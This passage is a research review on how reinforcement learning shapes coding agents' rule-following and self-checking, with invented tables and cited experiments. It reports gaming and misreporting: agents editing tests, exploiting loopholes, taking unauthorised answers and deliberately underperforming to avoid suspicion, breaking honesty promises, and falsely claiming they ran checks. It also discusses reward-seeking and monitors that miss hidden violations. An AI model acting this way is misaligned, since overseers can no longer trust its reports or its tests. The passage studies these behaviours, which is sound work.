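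The following success rates are invented. They are for an agent that currently obeys each rule half the time and receives a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing.

| Rule | Success when obeying | Success when not | D | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name functions in snake_case | 60% | 50% | +0.10 | +0.025 |
| Put `# @tracked` in every function | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Make a separate commit after every edit | 40% | 50% | −0.10 | −0.025 |
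| Do not edit the tests | 50% | 90% | −0.40 | −0.100 |

The naming rule helps because the tests call functions by name. The marker comment doesn't change what the code does. Extra commits use up steps, so some attempts reach the step limit before finishing. The last row assumes the agent can edit the tests that determine its reward. For rules about running the tests, D could be positive or negative, since a test run can reveal mistakes but also uses up steps.

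With a step size of 1, the agent's compliance with the naming rule rises from 50% to 90% in about 130 updates and takes another 950 to reach 99%. Compliance with the commit rule falls to 10% in about 130 updates, and compliance with the rule against editing tests falls to 10% in about 33. Compliance with the marker comment rule stays at 50%. The step size is arbitrary, so only the ratios between the update counts are meaningful.

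### Behaviour that the agent rarely tries

The same formula implies that an agent learns a behaviour very slowly if it rarely tries it, and not at all if it never does, even when the behaviour is useful. With D at +0.10, compliance takes about 130 updates to reach 50% if it starts at 10%, about 1,080 if it starts at 1%, and about 10,100 if it starts at 0.1%.

Sampling also makes a rarely followed instruction harder to learn. Many training methods compare a small group of attempts at the same task. If the agent obeys the instruction in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight has a 92% chance (0.99⁸) of containing no example of obedience to reinforce.

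Two other analyses describe a similar dependence on the starting point. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation in which an attempt's probability changes in proportion to its current value. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this kind of process "rich-get-richer" because a model's final solution can depend on which strategies it happened to explore first.

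How much rarity slows learning depends on the training method. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derived a more general result that doesn't reduce the model to one number. They define reinforcement as the factor by which an update multiplies the probability of a given attempt. The change in a trait's frequency then equals the covariance between the trait and the reinforcement, which biologists call the Price equation.

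For a trait that is either present or absent, such as obeying a rule, this covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference in average reinforcement between attempts with the trait and attempts without it. This expression has the same form as the one in the simpler calculation, but it gives the change in p itself rather than in θ. If the difference in reinforcement stays constant and small, a rule obeyed 1% of the time at the start takes only about twice as long to reach 50% as one obeyed 10% of the time, compared with eight times as long in the simpler calculation.

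In both versions, training cannot reinforce behaviour that never occurs. Soubki and colleagues simulated a learner with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, and gave some answers a trait that the reward ignored. The trait spread when it tended to occur in good answers and declined when it tended to occur in bad ones. If no answer had the trait, training could not change how common it was.

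### A rule can benefit from success it didn't cause

D is only a difference between two averages, so training can reinforce obeying a rule even when obeying it doesn't cause success. Suppose an agent adds the marker comment mostly in attempts where it also reads the code carefully. Those attempts pass more often, so D is positive and training makes the comment more common, although the comment does nothing for the tests. If the agent tends to leave out the comment in attempts that pass, training makes it rarer. Comparing attempts at the same task removes any effect of some tasks being easier than others, but it doesn't remove the effect of other differences between attempts, such as how carefully the agent reads the code.

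Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking and produced it in a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They trained the model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that mentioned an answer another person had suggested, and rewarded only correct answers. They varied how often the suggestion was right during training. When it was right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Agreement itself wasn't rewarded, but it had often accompanied a correct answer. The Price equation closely described the change as it happened.

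So a rule's effect on the tests is not enough to predict how training changes compliance with it. Measuring D for a real rule requires recorded training attempts, which laboratories have but outside researchers usually don't.

### Whether this could produce the two peaks

A steady push towards 0% or 100% compliance is one possible cause of the pattern Voria and colleagues found in real projects. This explanation depends on several assumptions, and nobody appears to have tested it by tracking compliance with individual project rules during a coding agent's reinforcement learning.

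The sign of D has to stay the same for long enough, but it can change as the agent improves. An agent that learns to finish in fewer steps has room for extra commits, so the commit rule no longer lowers its success rate. D is also zero on any task that the agent always or never solves, because obedience then makes no difference to the reward.

For many project rules, D is probably close to zero throughout, because hidden tests can't detect most matters of coding style. Apart from the effects of hitchhiking and chance, reinforcement learning should leave compliance with these rules at the level set by earlier training, so habit remains the better explanation for it.

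The most important assumption concerns rules that the model never met in training. The calculation gives each rule its own p, but real context files are full of rules that exist in only one project. What happens to those depends on what the model learns from the rules and tasks it did see:

- It may learn particular behaviours, such as naming functions in the way the tests expect. It would then keep a new rule mainly when the rule asks for something it already does.
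- It may learn to give instructions in general more weight or less. Compliance with all rules would then rise or fall together, which would not by itself split them into two groups.
- It may learn to judge what the score depends on. It would then keep new rules that seem likely to affect the score and neglect the rest, which could produce two peaks even among rules it had never seen.

Choosing between these requires experiments on trained models, because theory is of little help. Brown and Young (2026) write in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that researchers lack a principled understanding of how an agent's training history shapes its behaviour in new environments.

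### Training that rewards only the answer

The simplest such experiment is to train a model only to get right answers and then test whether it still follows unrelated instructions. Fu, Gu and colleagues did this with mathematics in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025). Their benchmark, MathIF, has 420 maths problems, each with one to three added instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas, answering in Chinese or ending with a set phrase. The best of the 23 reasoning models they tested followed every instruction in 50.7% of the problems.

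They then trained four small Qwen models on about 40,000 maths problems. Some learned by reinforcement alone, some by imitating a stronger model's long written reasoning, and some by imitation followed by reinforcement. One version of the reward added a bonus of 0.1 when the model marked off its reasoning in the expected format. The table shows the share of problems in which the model followed every added instruction.

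| Model | Before | Reinforcement | Reinforcement with format bonus | Imitation | Imitation, then reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0% | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% | 10.5% | 14.5% | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3% | 8.3% | 7.6% | 7.9% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8% | 7.9% | 7.9% | 8.1% | 8.6% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning consistently weakens instruction-following, and their results do point that way, but most of the drops are tiny. After reinforcement learning alone, three of the models followed the instructions on two to eight fewer problems out of 420, which could be chance. Only Qwen2.5-7B dropped substantially, from 67 problems to 44, while its average score on maths benchmarks rose from 13.6% to 28.4%.

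Imitation also lowered compliance, and in three of the four models it lowered it more than reinforcement alone did. Adding reinforcement after imitation had little further effect. Since imitation involves no reward, at least part of the drop must have a cause other than a negative D.

One possible explanation is that longer reasoning puts more text between the instruction and the model's final answer, much as a long coding session puts more text after the context file. Fu and colleagues tested this by repeating the instruction at the end of the reasoning. This raised the share of problems in which Qwen3-32B followed every instruction from 43.8% to 59.3%, so the model had not lost the ability to comply. However, its share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

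They also continued the reinforcement learning of another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with different limits on response length. Responses over the limit received no reward. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, compliance rose from 17.1% to 19.0% while maths performance fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, compliance fell to 14.3% and maths performance rose to 39.8%. Both runs rewarded correct answers, so whether compliance rose or fell seems to have depended on how long training allowed the model to reason. However, the changes in compliance amount to 8 and 12 problems, and compliance followed no smooth trend at the limits in between.

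A later benchmark, *ReasonIF* (2025), tested instructions about the reasoning itself, such as which language to reason in. The best open model tested complied in fewer than 25% of cases, and compliance fell further on harder problems. Training usually scores the final answer rather than the reasoning, so one would expect models to follow instructions about reasoning poorly. But the benchmark tested finished models, and without a comparison from before their training, the results can't show that training caused the problem.

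### A coding model that forgot its instructions

Evidence from coding agents is scarcer because few laboratories describe their training in detail. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two models built for long programming tasks, is an exception. It states that without explicit training on instruction-following, reinforcement learning tends to cause "catastrophic forgetting" of behaviour such as respecting tool restrictions or output-format rules. These rules were in the system message, not in a context file.

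The report also lists how Poolside scored each attempt, which makes it possible to see what D would be for some rules. The scoring program applied these checks in order and stopped at the first one that failed:

1. A malformed tool call or similar formatting error earned −0.1.
2. Stopping before a minimum number of tool calls also earned −0.1.
3. Running out of time or steps earned 0.
4. Otherwise the attempt earned 1 if it passed the task's tests and 0 if it failed.

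A further penalty of −0.05 applied to the text of any single step whose tool call produced an error.

Under this scheme, a rule that takes many extra steps can push attempts over the limit, and the reward does not make up for those losses unless the rule also helps the agent pass the tests. An agent that followed the invented rule about asking before deleting a file would end its turn by asking, so the attempt would score −0.1 if the question came early and probably 0 if it came later. The final score also applies to every token in the attempt, so a harmless marker comment is reinforced or discouraged along with everything else the agent wrote.

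Poolside dealt with the forgetting before reinforcement learning, in the stage where the model learns to imitate demonstrations. The researchers used another model to generate requirements suited to each coding task and added them to the system message. Teacher models then produced demonstrations that solved the task while following the requirements. To measure progress, the researchers added similar requirements to SWE-bench Verified, the collection of bug reports used in several earlier experiments, and tracked both the share of tasks solved and how well the agent followed the requirements. A language model judged compliance with each requirement separately.

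They compared versions of the training data that differed in the number of requirements, the choice of teacher model, how strictly they filtered the demonstrations, and whether they kept the original system message, which they eventually dropped. They found that simple templates worked well enough to replace custom grading criteria. According to the report, this work improved both instruction-following and the share of tasks solved, but it gives no figures for the size of either improvement or of the forgetting.

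In the calculation, better demonstrations raise p before reinforcement learning starts but don't change D. The higher rate should mostly persist for rules with a D near zero, and gradually decline for rules that lower the agent's chance of success. Measuring each type of rule separately could test this.

The calculation doesn't fit well with Poolside's report that, without the extra training, over half of the agentic tasks earned no reward because the model broke a system-message rule before its code was evaluated. If breaking a rule meant a reward of zero, D was strongly positive, and reinforcement learning should have taught the model to obey unless it almost never obeyed in the first place. But the published list of checks includes none for system-message rules, so it isn't clear where these zeros came from.

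### Learning what the grader wants

A model that learns to judge what its score depends on could decide whether to follow a rule it has never seen based on whether anyone seems likely to check. Researchers use the term reward-seeking for the general tendency to reason about what will score highly and act on it. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from reward-hacking, in which a model scores highly through actions its designers didn't intend, whether or not it thinks about reward. A reward-seeking model may behave well if it expects a grader to catch misbehavior.

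A reward-seeking model and an obedient one are hard to tell apart when the grader rewards obedience. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that graders prefer one coding style and users another, and the other copy's documents reversed those preferences. If each copy then wrote code in the style its supposed grader preferred, the model's beliefs about grading must have caused the difference.

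They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones on small choices such as whether to use double quotes, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. When the documents described a conflict between two authorities other than the grader, the results changed comparatively little during training.

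These style choices resemble the rules in a context file, but the most striking result comes from a coding task in which the agent had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, then had to choose between keeping that promise and completing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, in about 300 runs per condition.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards task completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
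|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise at close to the 87% rate even before it had read any of the documents, so by default it behaved as though completing the task was what mattered. Once it believed that honesty earned the reward, it was very honest in 91% of runs.

If coding agents treat context files the same way, they should follow rules that resemble things graders check and neglect those that don't. Hidden tests would never check the policies that agents most often broke in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, such as disclosing the use of AI. But this is a conjecture, because Højmark and colleagues didn't test context files. Agents in other experiments also added marker comments, which no hidden test would check either. The o3 versions, moreover, lacked the safety training that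 released models receive.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a small course project, and Olmo 3's training differs from o3's in many ways, so it doesn't refute the o3 result. But it suggests that training on verifiable tasks isn't enough to produce reward-seeking.

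The variety of the training tasks may partly explain the difference. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In this model, enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant, even if it starts out very rare.

An agent can learn to use snake_case only from tasks where naming matters, but every task reinforces working out what the grader checks, because that can help in all of them. Coding agents train on a wide range of projects, which gives this general strategy an advantage over thousands of narrow ones. But the model is too simple to predict how strong the tendency should be in any particular agent. Predicting that would take measurements from real training runs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a mathematical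 framework for making such measurements. The framework quantifies which training pressures make a trait more common, and the researchers verified it on different models and training pipelines.

### Rules that forbid a shortcut

Rewarding task completion pushes hardest against a rule when the rule forbids an easy way to score. In the invented example, agents that edit the tests succeed 90% of the time and agents that leave them alone succeed 50% of the time, so D is −0.40. ImpossibleBench creates this kind of conflict with tasks that no honest solution can pass, and frontier models of 2025 frequently cheated on them.

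*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that language models trained in four games with loopholes often learned to exploit them without being told to. In one game the model could tamper with its reward, and in another it evaluated its own work.

Laboratories have reported similar behaviour in newer models, and Højmark and colleagues collected examples. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos describes a model that accessed the correct answers without authorisation, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adapted their output to it. These are individual cases, so they show that the behaviour occurs but not how often.

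Rewarding an agent for breaking one rule could also make it less likely to follow others, if the training teaches it mainly to satisfy the grader. Højmark and colleagues compared the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. Changing what the models believed about the grader shifted the ordinary version's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating version's by 86.

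Developers can change D by changing the environment, most directly by removing the shortcut so that an agent gains nothing by looking for the answers. Poolside found that agents could cheat on all four benchmarks in its report by finding the solution in the project's leaked history or on the web. It removed the leaked history from the affected benchmarks.

Another method is to detect violations and give them no reward. Suppose a monitor catches a share q of the attempts that edit the tests. Those attempts then earn an average of 0.9(1 − q), while honest attempts still earn 0.5. D becomes

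0.5 − 0.9(1 − q),

which is positive once q exceeds 44%. The monitor doesn't have to be perfect to reverse the push on average. But the violations it misses still earn more than honest work, so training may also favour ways of editing the tests that the monitor can't see.

Similar measures may explain why the models Zhang tested never edited the tests without permission, even though no honest fix could pass. The developers haven't published enough about the models' training to show whether they removed shortcuts, penalised their use or trained the models in other ways.

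### Rewarding compliance itself

Reinforcement learning can improve compliance considerably when the reward includes it. For *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) assembled about 22,000 requests with an average of 6.2 constraints each. Programs checked length, format and keywords, while a reasoning model judged the rest, such as style. The reward was the average of the two scores. The table shows results for two models before and after this training.

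| Test | Tülu 3 SFT, before | After | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following checkable instructions) | 68.4% | 84.5% | 59.9% | 75.6% |
| SysBench (following system messages) | 33.2% | 54.7% | 16.9% | 26.5% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 78.8% | 83.4% | 87.0% | 90.0% |
| Omni-MATH (harder maths) | 11.4% | 12.4% | 35.0% | 33.6% |

Both models became much better at following instructions, and their other abilities stayed roughly the same or improved. Any conflict between obedience and problem-solving in the maths experiments is therefore not inevitable and depends at least partly on what training rewards.

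Before training, Peng and colleagues let both models answer each IFEval request up to 64 times. The share of requests with at least one fully compliant answer was over 20 points higher than with a single try. The models already complied some of the time, so reinforcement had compliant answers to reward.

The SysBench result matters most for standing instructions, because system messages apply to a whole conversation, as context files do. The models improved on SysBench even though their training data consisted of single requests in English. Rewarding many kinds of constraint seems to have taught them a general habit of following instructions, which can extend to rules outside the training data. However, the constraints were mostly about the wording and form of one reply, and none required an agent to spend an hour on extra checks or to abandon its task.

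For rules that make the task harder, the size of the reward for compliance matters. Suppose a coding agent earns its usual task reward plus a bonus b whenever a checker finds that it obeyed. Let h be the probability that the checker approves an attempt that obeyed, and f the probability that it wrongly approves one that didn't. The new difference in reward is

D + b(h − f).

The rule about separate commits has a D of −0.10. With a perfect checker, any bonus above 0.10 would make training favor obeying the rule. With a checker that approves 90% of obedient attempts and 40% of disobedient ones, the bonus would have to exceed 0.20. If the checker approves both at the same rate, a bonus of any size has no effect. This is a practical problem for project rules, since many of the checkers in the study by Voria and colleagues were faulty.

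A laboratory could instead reward an attempt only if it both passes the tests and obeys the rule. Disobedient attempts would then earn nothing and obedient ones would earn 0.40 on average, so D would be +0.40 without the laboratory having to choose a bonus. The agent would still have an incentive to complete the task.

This combined reward fails for rules that require the agent to submit nothing, such as a ban on AI contributions. The agent earns zero whether it obeys the ban, because it passes no tests, or ignores it, because it breaks the rule, so training reinforces neither choice. With the task reward alone, D is −0.50 for an agent that would otherwise succeed half the time. To make declining more likely, the laboratory would have to reward it directly, with more than the agent's average reward for submitting a fix.

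## Whether agents learn to skip verification

Of the six invented rules, "Run the tests with `make test` before you finish" is the hardest to classify, because a task reward could make an agent either more or less likely to follow it.

Training that rewards an agent for passing hidden tests could teach it to skip the project's own tests. Hidden tests score only the final code, and running the project's tests doesn't change that code. If the project's tests would have passed, an agent that runs them earns the same reward as one that doesn't, but uses steps it might have needed. Over many attempts, training would then favour agents that submit straight after their last edit.

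But training could also teach the agent to check. Some drafts contain mistakes, and an agent that runs the tests can find and fix them before it submits. Attempts that include a check would then pass more often, so training would reinforce checking even though nobody rewards it directly.

### When a check raises the score

Each hypothesis can hold under different conditions. Training favours checking when D, the average reward of attempts that check minus that of attempts that don't, is positive. Suppose that a share w of drafts is wrong and that a check leads the agent to fix a share s of those. Suppose also that a share c of all attempts would have passed but run out of steps because of the check. Then

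D = ws − c.

These figures are invented:

| Situation | w | s | c | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks, generous step limit | 40% | 25% | 1% | +0.09 |
| Hard tasks, tight step limit | 40% | 25% | 12% | −0.02 |
| Easy tasks, generous step limit | 4% | 25% | 1% | 0 |
| Hard tasks, check that misses most errors | 40% | 2% | 1% | −0.002 |

An agent's drafts improve during training, so w falls and D can change sign. Checking might therefore become more common early in training and less common later.

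The value of s depends on the kind of check. A linter seldom finds anything that would make a hidden test fail, so for a rule that requires running a linter, D is close to −c. A project's existing tests can also miss errors in a new feature. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined requests that ten models got wrong and found that 59% of the failures followed a clean local run, meaning that the agent had checked its work and the check had not revealed the problem. The share ranged from 47% to 77% across models.

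*CodeMidas* (2026) gives a rough estimate of D for one kind of check. Among attempts at the same task by the same model version, the pass rate was 4.2 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.6) when the agent wrote and ran its own checks. That difference is large enough for training to reinforce checking, even if some of it comes from the agent's other habits in careful attempts.

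### Rules that require checks

Some projects in RepoComplianceBench, the benchmark of open-source contribution rules, require certain checks before submission. An agent broke such a rule only if it ran none of the required checks. The table shows how often agents complied in tests by Yang and colleagues.

| Condition | GPT-5.3-Codex | Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
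| Unaided | 4% | 42% | 54% | 92% |
| Reminder that a policy exists | 8% | 46% | 48% | 84% |
| Rule quoted in AGENTS.md | 8% | 42% | 46% | 92% |
| After one feedback message | 100% | 90% | 97% | 100% |

Quoting the rule in the prompt had almost no effect. Together, the four agents ran a required check in 48 of 103 runs with the rule in the prompt and 49 of 102 without it. The samples are small, but they make an average increase of more than about ten percentage points unlikely. For these agents, the baseline rate of checking predicts compliance far better than the presence of the rule in the file.

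The differences between agents are much larger. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 ran in the same harness, but one checked its work in 4% of runs and the other in 92%. Yang and colleagues describe verification as behaving like a fixed trait of the system, and in this case the trait must come from the model rather than the harness.

Agents that skip the checks are usually able to run them. In the 62 runs where a message pointed out the omission, agents then ran the checks in 58, including all 27 by GPT-5.3-Codex. That message came after the agent had finished its fix, when running the checks was the main thing left to do. A line in AGENTS.md, by contrast, has to influence the agent at the end of a long session, when it could just as easily stop.

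None of this shows that reinforcement learning caused the low rates, because the published results cover only the four finished models and no earlier versions of them. Demonstrations that end at the last edit could also teach a model to stop there. And if rewarding completion always taught agents to skip checks, GPT-5.5's 92% would be hard to explain, since it presumably had plenty of training on coding tasks too.

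### Checking before and after training

Several research groups have compared a model's checking at different points in reinforcement learning. Tang, Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to fix bugs, with a reward of 1 if the fix passed the task's tests and 0 otherwise (*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, 2026). Du, Jiang and colleagues used a similar reward with a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (*LEGO-RL*, 2026). Mehta and Chen rewarded an attempt only if every hidden test passed (*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, 2026). These three studies and *CodeMidas* measured checking differently, so the rows below can be compared by direction of change but not by amount.

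| Source | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Test runs per attempt | 2.87 | 1.58 |
| Du and colleagues | Attempts that reread a file after editing it | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Mehta and Chen | Attempts that ran tests after the last code change | 83.9% | 91.9% |
| *CodeMidas* | Different checking commands after an edit | 2.03 | 2.53 |

Checking increased in three of the four, although rereading an edited file is a weaker check than running tests. The exception is the best evidence that training can reduce checking. Tang and colleagues saw a similar fall of 44% in a second training run, which gave the model written advice on repair strategies. In a third, where the harness also had a testing tool and reminded the agent about missing checks, test runs still fell by 57%.

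The turn limit may explain why this study differs. Tang and colleagues allowed at most 60 turns per attempt, and the average attempt in the basic training run used 52, so an extra test run could easily prevent the agent from submitting in time. Du and colleagues gave their model a budget of 200,000 tokens, and its attempts grew from 46.6 turns to 83.1 during training. They also kept the test results of attempts that reached a turn or token limit, so an agent with a correct fix had little to lose by checking it again.

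Other explanations are possible. Tang and colleagues trained the model on the same 1,058 tasks twice and compared the start of the first pass with the start of the second. By the second pass, the model had already practised on those tasks, so it may have needed fewer tests to find a fix. With an average of 1.58 test runs, the agent could also have run at least one test in nearly every attempt, which would mean it was repeating tests less often rather than skipping verification. The researchers trained each version only once and say they can't establish the cause from their figures.

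One of the researchers' later changes suggests that some of the missing tests would have been useful. They changed the tool that prepares the agent's fix for submission so that it ran related tests automatically, and a message then reported any failures. The pass rate was 6.3% higher than with the previous harness, but each version had only 184 attempts, so the gain was at most ten more successes. They also tried asking the agent to run one more test when the automatic ones had given no evidence, but the pass rate fell by 2.3% and they rejected the change.

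### Better checks, not only more of them

An agent can run many tests without testing the change it made. Mehta and Chen describe a task in Element Web, a messaging program, that required the agent to read login settings from a new, stable entry. The untrained model looked the entry up under the wrong name. It ran the existing tests, the type checker and the linters, none of which used the new entry, and reported that it had verified the change. The trained model made the same mistake, but then wrote a temporary test for the new entry. The test failed, so the model found the right name, corrected the code and deleted the test.

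Both attempts would have complied with a rule that said only "run the tests". Only the second passed the hidden tests, so a reward based on them favours writing a test like the second attempt's. On SWE-bench Pro V2, a set of software engineering tasks, the share of attempts in which the agent created its own test or scratch file rose from 14.3% to 32.6% after training. On DeepSWE, another benchmark, the share was already 82.6% before training and rose only to 85.9%.

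An agent can also check its work better while taking fewer steps. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), the median number of steps on DeepSWE fell from 150 to 98 after training. On tasks that only the trained model solved, it tested what the task required, while the untrained model had tested its own implementation. A drop in steps, or even in test runs, is therefore weak evidence that an agent has stopped verifying its work.

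Rewarding a coding agent only for correct code doesn't always improve how it checks its work, but rewarding the checks directly can. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) compared several kinds of reinforcement learning, all starting from the same model. When only correctness was rewarded, the share of tasks solved rose from 35.2% to 39.6%, but verification precision, a score for the agent's own checks, rose only from 26.8 to 28.5. When the reward also covered verification, precision reached 41.7 and the model solved 43.0% of tasks.

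### Learning to check steps from the outcome alone

The clearest demonstration that rewarding outcomes can teach checking comes from models that judge other models' work. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave a model a problem and a proposed solution. The model wrote out its reasoning, labelled each step of the solution valid or invalid, and then predicted whether the final result was correct, with the reward depending only on that prediction.

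The step labels improved anyway. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a maths solution or recognise that there is none. One version of Qwen3-4B raised its score on it from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 after training on only about 3,200 solutions. Inspecting the steps helped the model to predict the result, so the reward reinforced the inspection. The improvement depended on written reasoning. Another version of the model gained 13.9 points when it reasoned before giving its labels, but only 0.7 points when it did not.

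Fan and colleagues use information theory to show when this should work. Let T be the model's written reasoning, V the true validity of the steps, O the true outcome, and R what the model can tell from the solution before it starts reasoning. The amount of information that the reasoning contains about the steps, beyond what is already in R, satisfies

I(T; V | R) ≥ H(O | R) − H_b(P) − H(O | V, R).

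H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the outcome before any reasoning. The second is the uncertainty that corresponds to the model's error rate P in predicting the outcome. The last is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if one knew which steps were valid.

Suppose solutions are equally likely to be right or wrong and the model can't tell which at first glance, so the first term is 1 bit. If the model then predicts the outcome wrongly 10% of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits. In maths, valid steps nearly guarantee a correct answer, so the last term might be 0.1 bits, and the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. If the last term is 0.6 bits, the right-hand side is slightly below zero, so the inequality doesn't guarantee that the reasoning contains any information about the steps.

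Fan and colleagues think agent tasks are closer to the second case. An agent can fail because it omitted a necessary action or gathered too little evidence, even though no single step was clearly wrong. On a benchmark of agent trajectories, the same training raised accuracy at finding the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the model.

A model can also learn a shortcut. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct apparently learned to recognise bad solutions without locating the error. It quickly became better at predicting outcomes, but its ability to find wrong steps peaked early and then declined.

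These results support the view that rewarding the outcome teaches models to check when the outcome depends on checking. They don't show whether the same is true of coding agents, because the models in this experiment only read finished work. They checked it through extra reasoning and didn't have to divide a limited number of turns between checking and editing.

### Checks skipped, ignored or falsely reported

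In office work, as in programming, agents sometimes don't do a required check, or do it and then act against the result. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 65 tasks in ten fictional companies. Each company has email, chat and other tools, and a handbook of 20 to 124 pages containing the rules. The prompts are short requests, such as dealing with the day's unread email according to the handbook. The researchers changed the rules for each task so that an agent couldn't rely on a version it remembered.

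Programs check 824 criteria, of which 592 require something to happen and 232 prohibit something. A run passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. Claude Fable 5 at its highest effort setting did best of the 30 configurations tested by July 2026, passing 36.2% of runs. Most leading configurations passed fewer than 25%. Many runs failed narrowly, and allowing one unmet criterion raised the pass rate of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting from 21.9% to about 46%.

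Panavas and colleagues read failed trajectories and found several recurring patterns, though they did not count them. Three concern verification:

- **The agent skips the check.** One handbook prohibits requesting insurance approval with laboratory results more than six months old. The results in the folder were one day too old, and their date was in the file name. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request without opening the file.
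- **The agent checks but ignores the result.** A manager had to approve any unexplained accounting entry above $5,000. For an entry of $7,500, the only approval came from the junior analyst who had spent the money. Opus 4.8 looked up the analyst's profile, then misidentified the analyst as the company's controller in its reasoning and cleared the entry.
- **The agent reports compliance falsely.** Gemini said it had followed the procedure strictly. Nearly every failed run ended with a confident statement of this kind, often citing the very sections that the agent had violated.

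The junior analyst case is a problem for any measure that records only whether a check took place. A coding agent that runs `make test`, sees a failure and submits anyway would satisfy the literal wording of the invented rule. It would also pass under RepoComplianceBench, which counts a failed check as run.

Training can reduce such failures when the reward depends on following the rules. Mehta and Chen trained a separate copy of Nemotron on office tasks in which breaking a prohibition reduced the reward to zero or below. After training, the model met an average of 67.6% of the criteria on a later version of HANDBOOK.md, up from 54.8%.

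They also tested this copy on AutomationBench, another set of office tasks. They compared it with a copy trained to answer questions about PDF documents, using a reward that included no prohibitions. Both copies completed more tasks than before. But the share of tasks in which the agent broke a rule fell from 37.3% to 32.5% for the copy trained with prohibitions and rose from 34.7% to 40.0% for the other. The two copies also differed in their training tasks, so the reward may not be the only cause of the difference.

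### How often agents claim checks they did not run

Hidden tests don't score the agent's final message. A reward based only on them gives the agent no direct reason to report its checks honestly or dishonestly, so D for an honest report is about zero. In RepoComplianceBench, some agents wrote that all tests passed when their command logs contained no matching check.

Estimates of how often agents falsely report verification depend heavily on what counts as a false report. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) counted runs in which the agent marked its work as verified without having run a relevant check after its final edit. It found 22 in 510 runs (4.3%) under one condition and 32 in 510 (6.3%) under the other, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures are approximate because an AI assistant judged the records.

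*AgentSWE* (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents and compared their final reports with the record of what they had done. Nine reports contained claims that the record contradicted, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. In four of them, the agent said that its code worked or that it had verified the code, although the final version had never run. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure was false.

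*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) set up small projects in which a shortcut looked like a finished job. In 12 runs, most of the 14 combinations of model and harness never reported success after taking the shortcut, while Codex and Gemini CLI each did so twice. This deliberate-looking deception seems to be rarer than the careless claims in the HANDBOOK.md trajectories, but the tasks were also much smaller.

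An agent's report can be true and still mislead. In one case from *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), an agent said that its one test passed, but the code then failed all three hidden tests. Users need to know which checks ran as well as whether they passed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) summarises work by Hasan and Biswas, who recommend linking an agent's status reports to its command log so that users don't have to rely on the agent's account.

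### An experiment that would decide the matter

The existing comparisons differ in model, step limit, tasks and measure, so they can't show why checking rose in some and fell in another. A decisive experiment would save versions of one model, called checkpoints, throughout reinforcement learning and give each the same new tasks in the same harness. Three features of the training would vary:

- **The step limit.** Some training runs would have a tight limit and others a generous one.
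- **The difficulty of the tasks.** Some runs would use tasks on which the model's first draft is usually right, and others tasks on which it is usually wrong.
- **The reward.** Most runs would reward only hidden tests. Others would add a reward for useful checks, as in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*.

If agents learn to skip checks because they gain nothing from them, checking should decline most when tasks are easy and limits are tight. If they learn to check because it finds errors, checking should increase most when tasks are hard and limits are generous. An equal decline under every condition would suggest another cause, such as a general drift towards shorter sessions.

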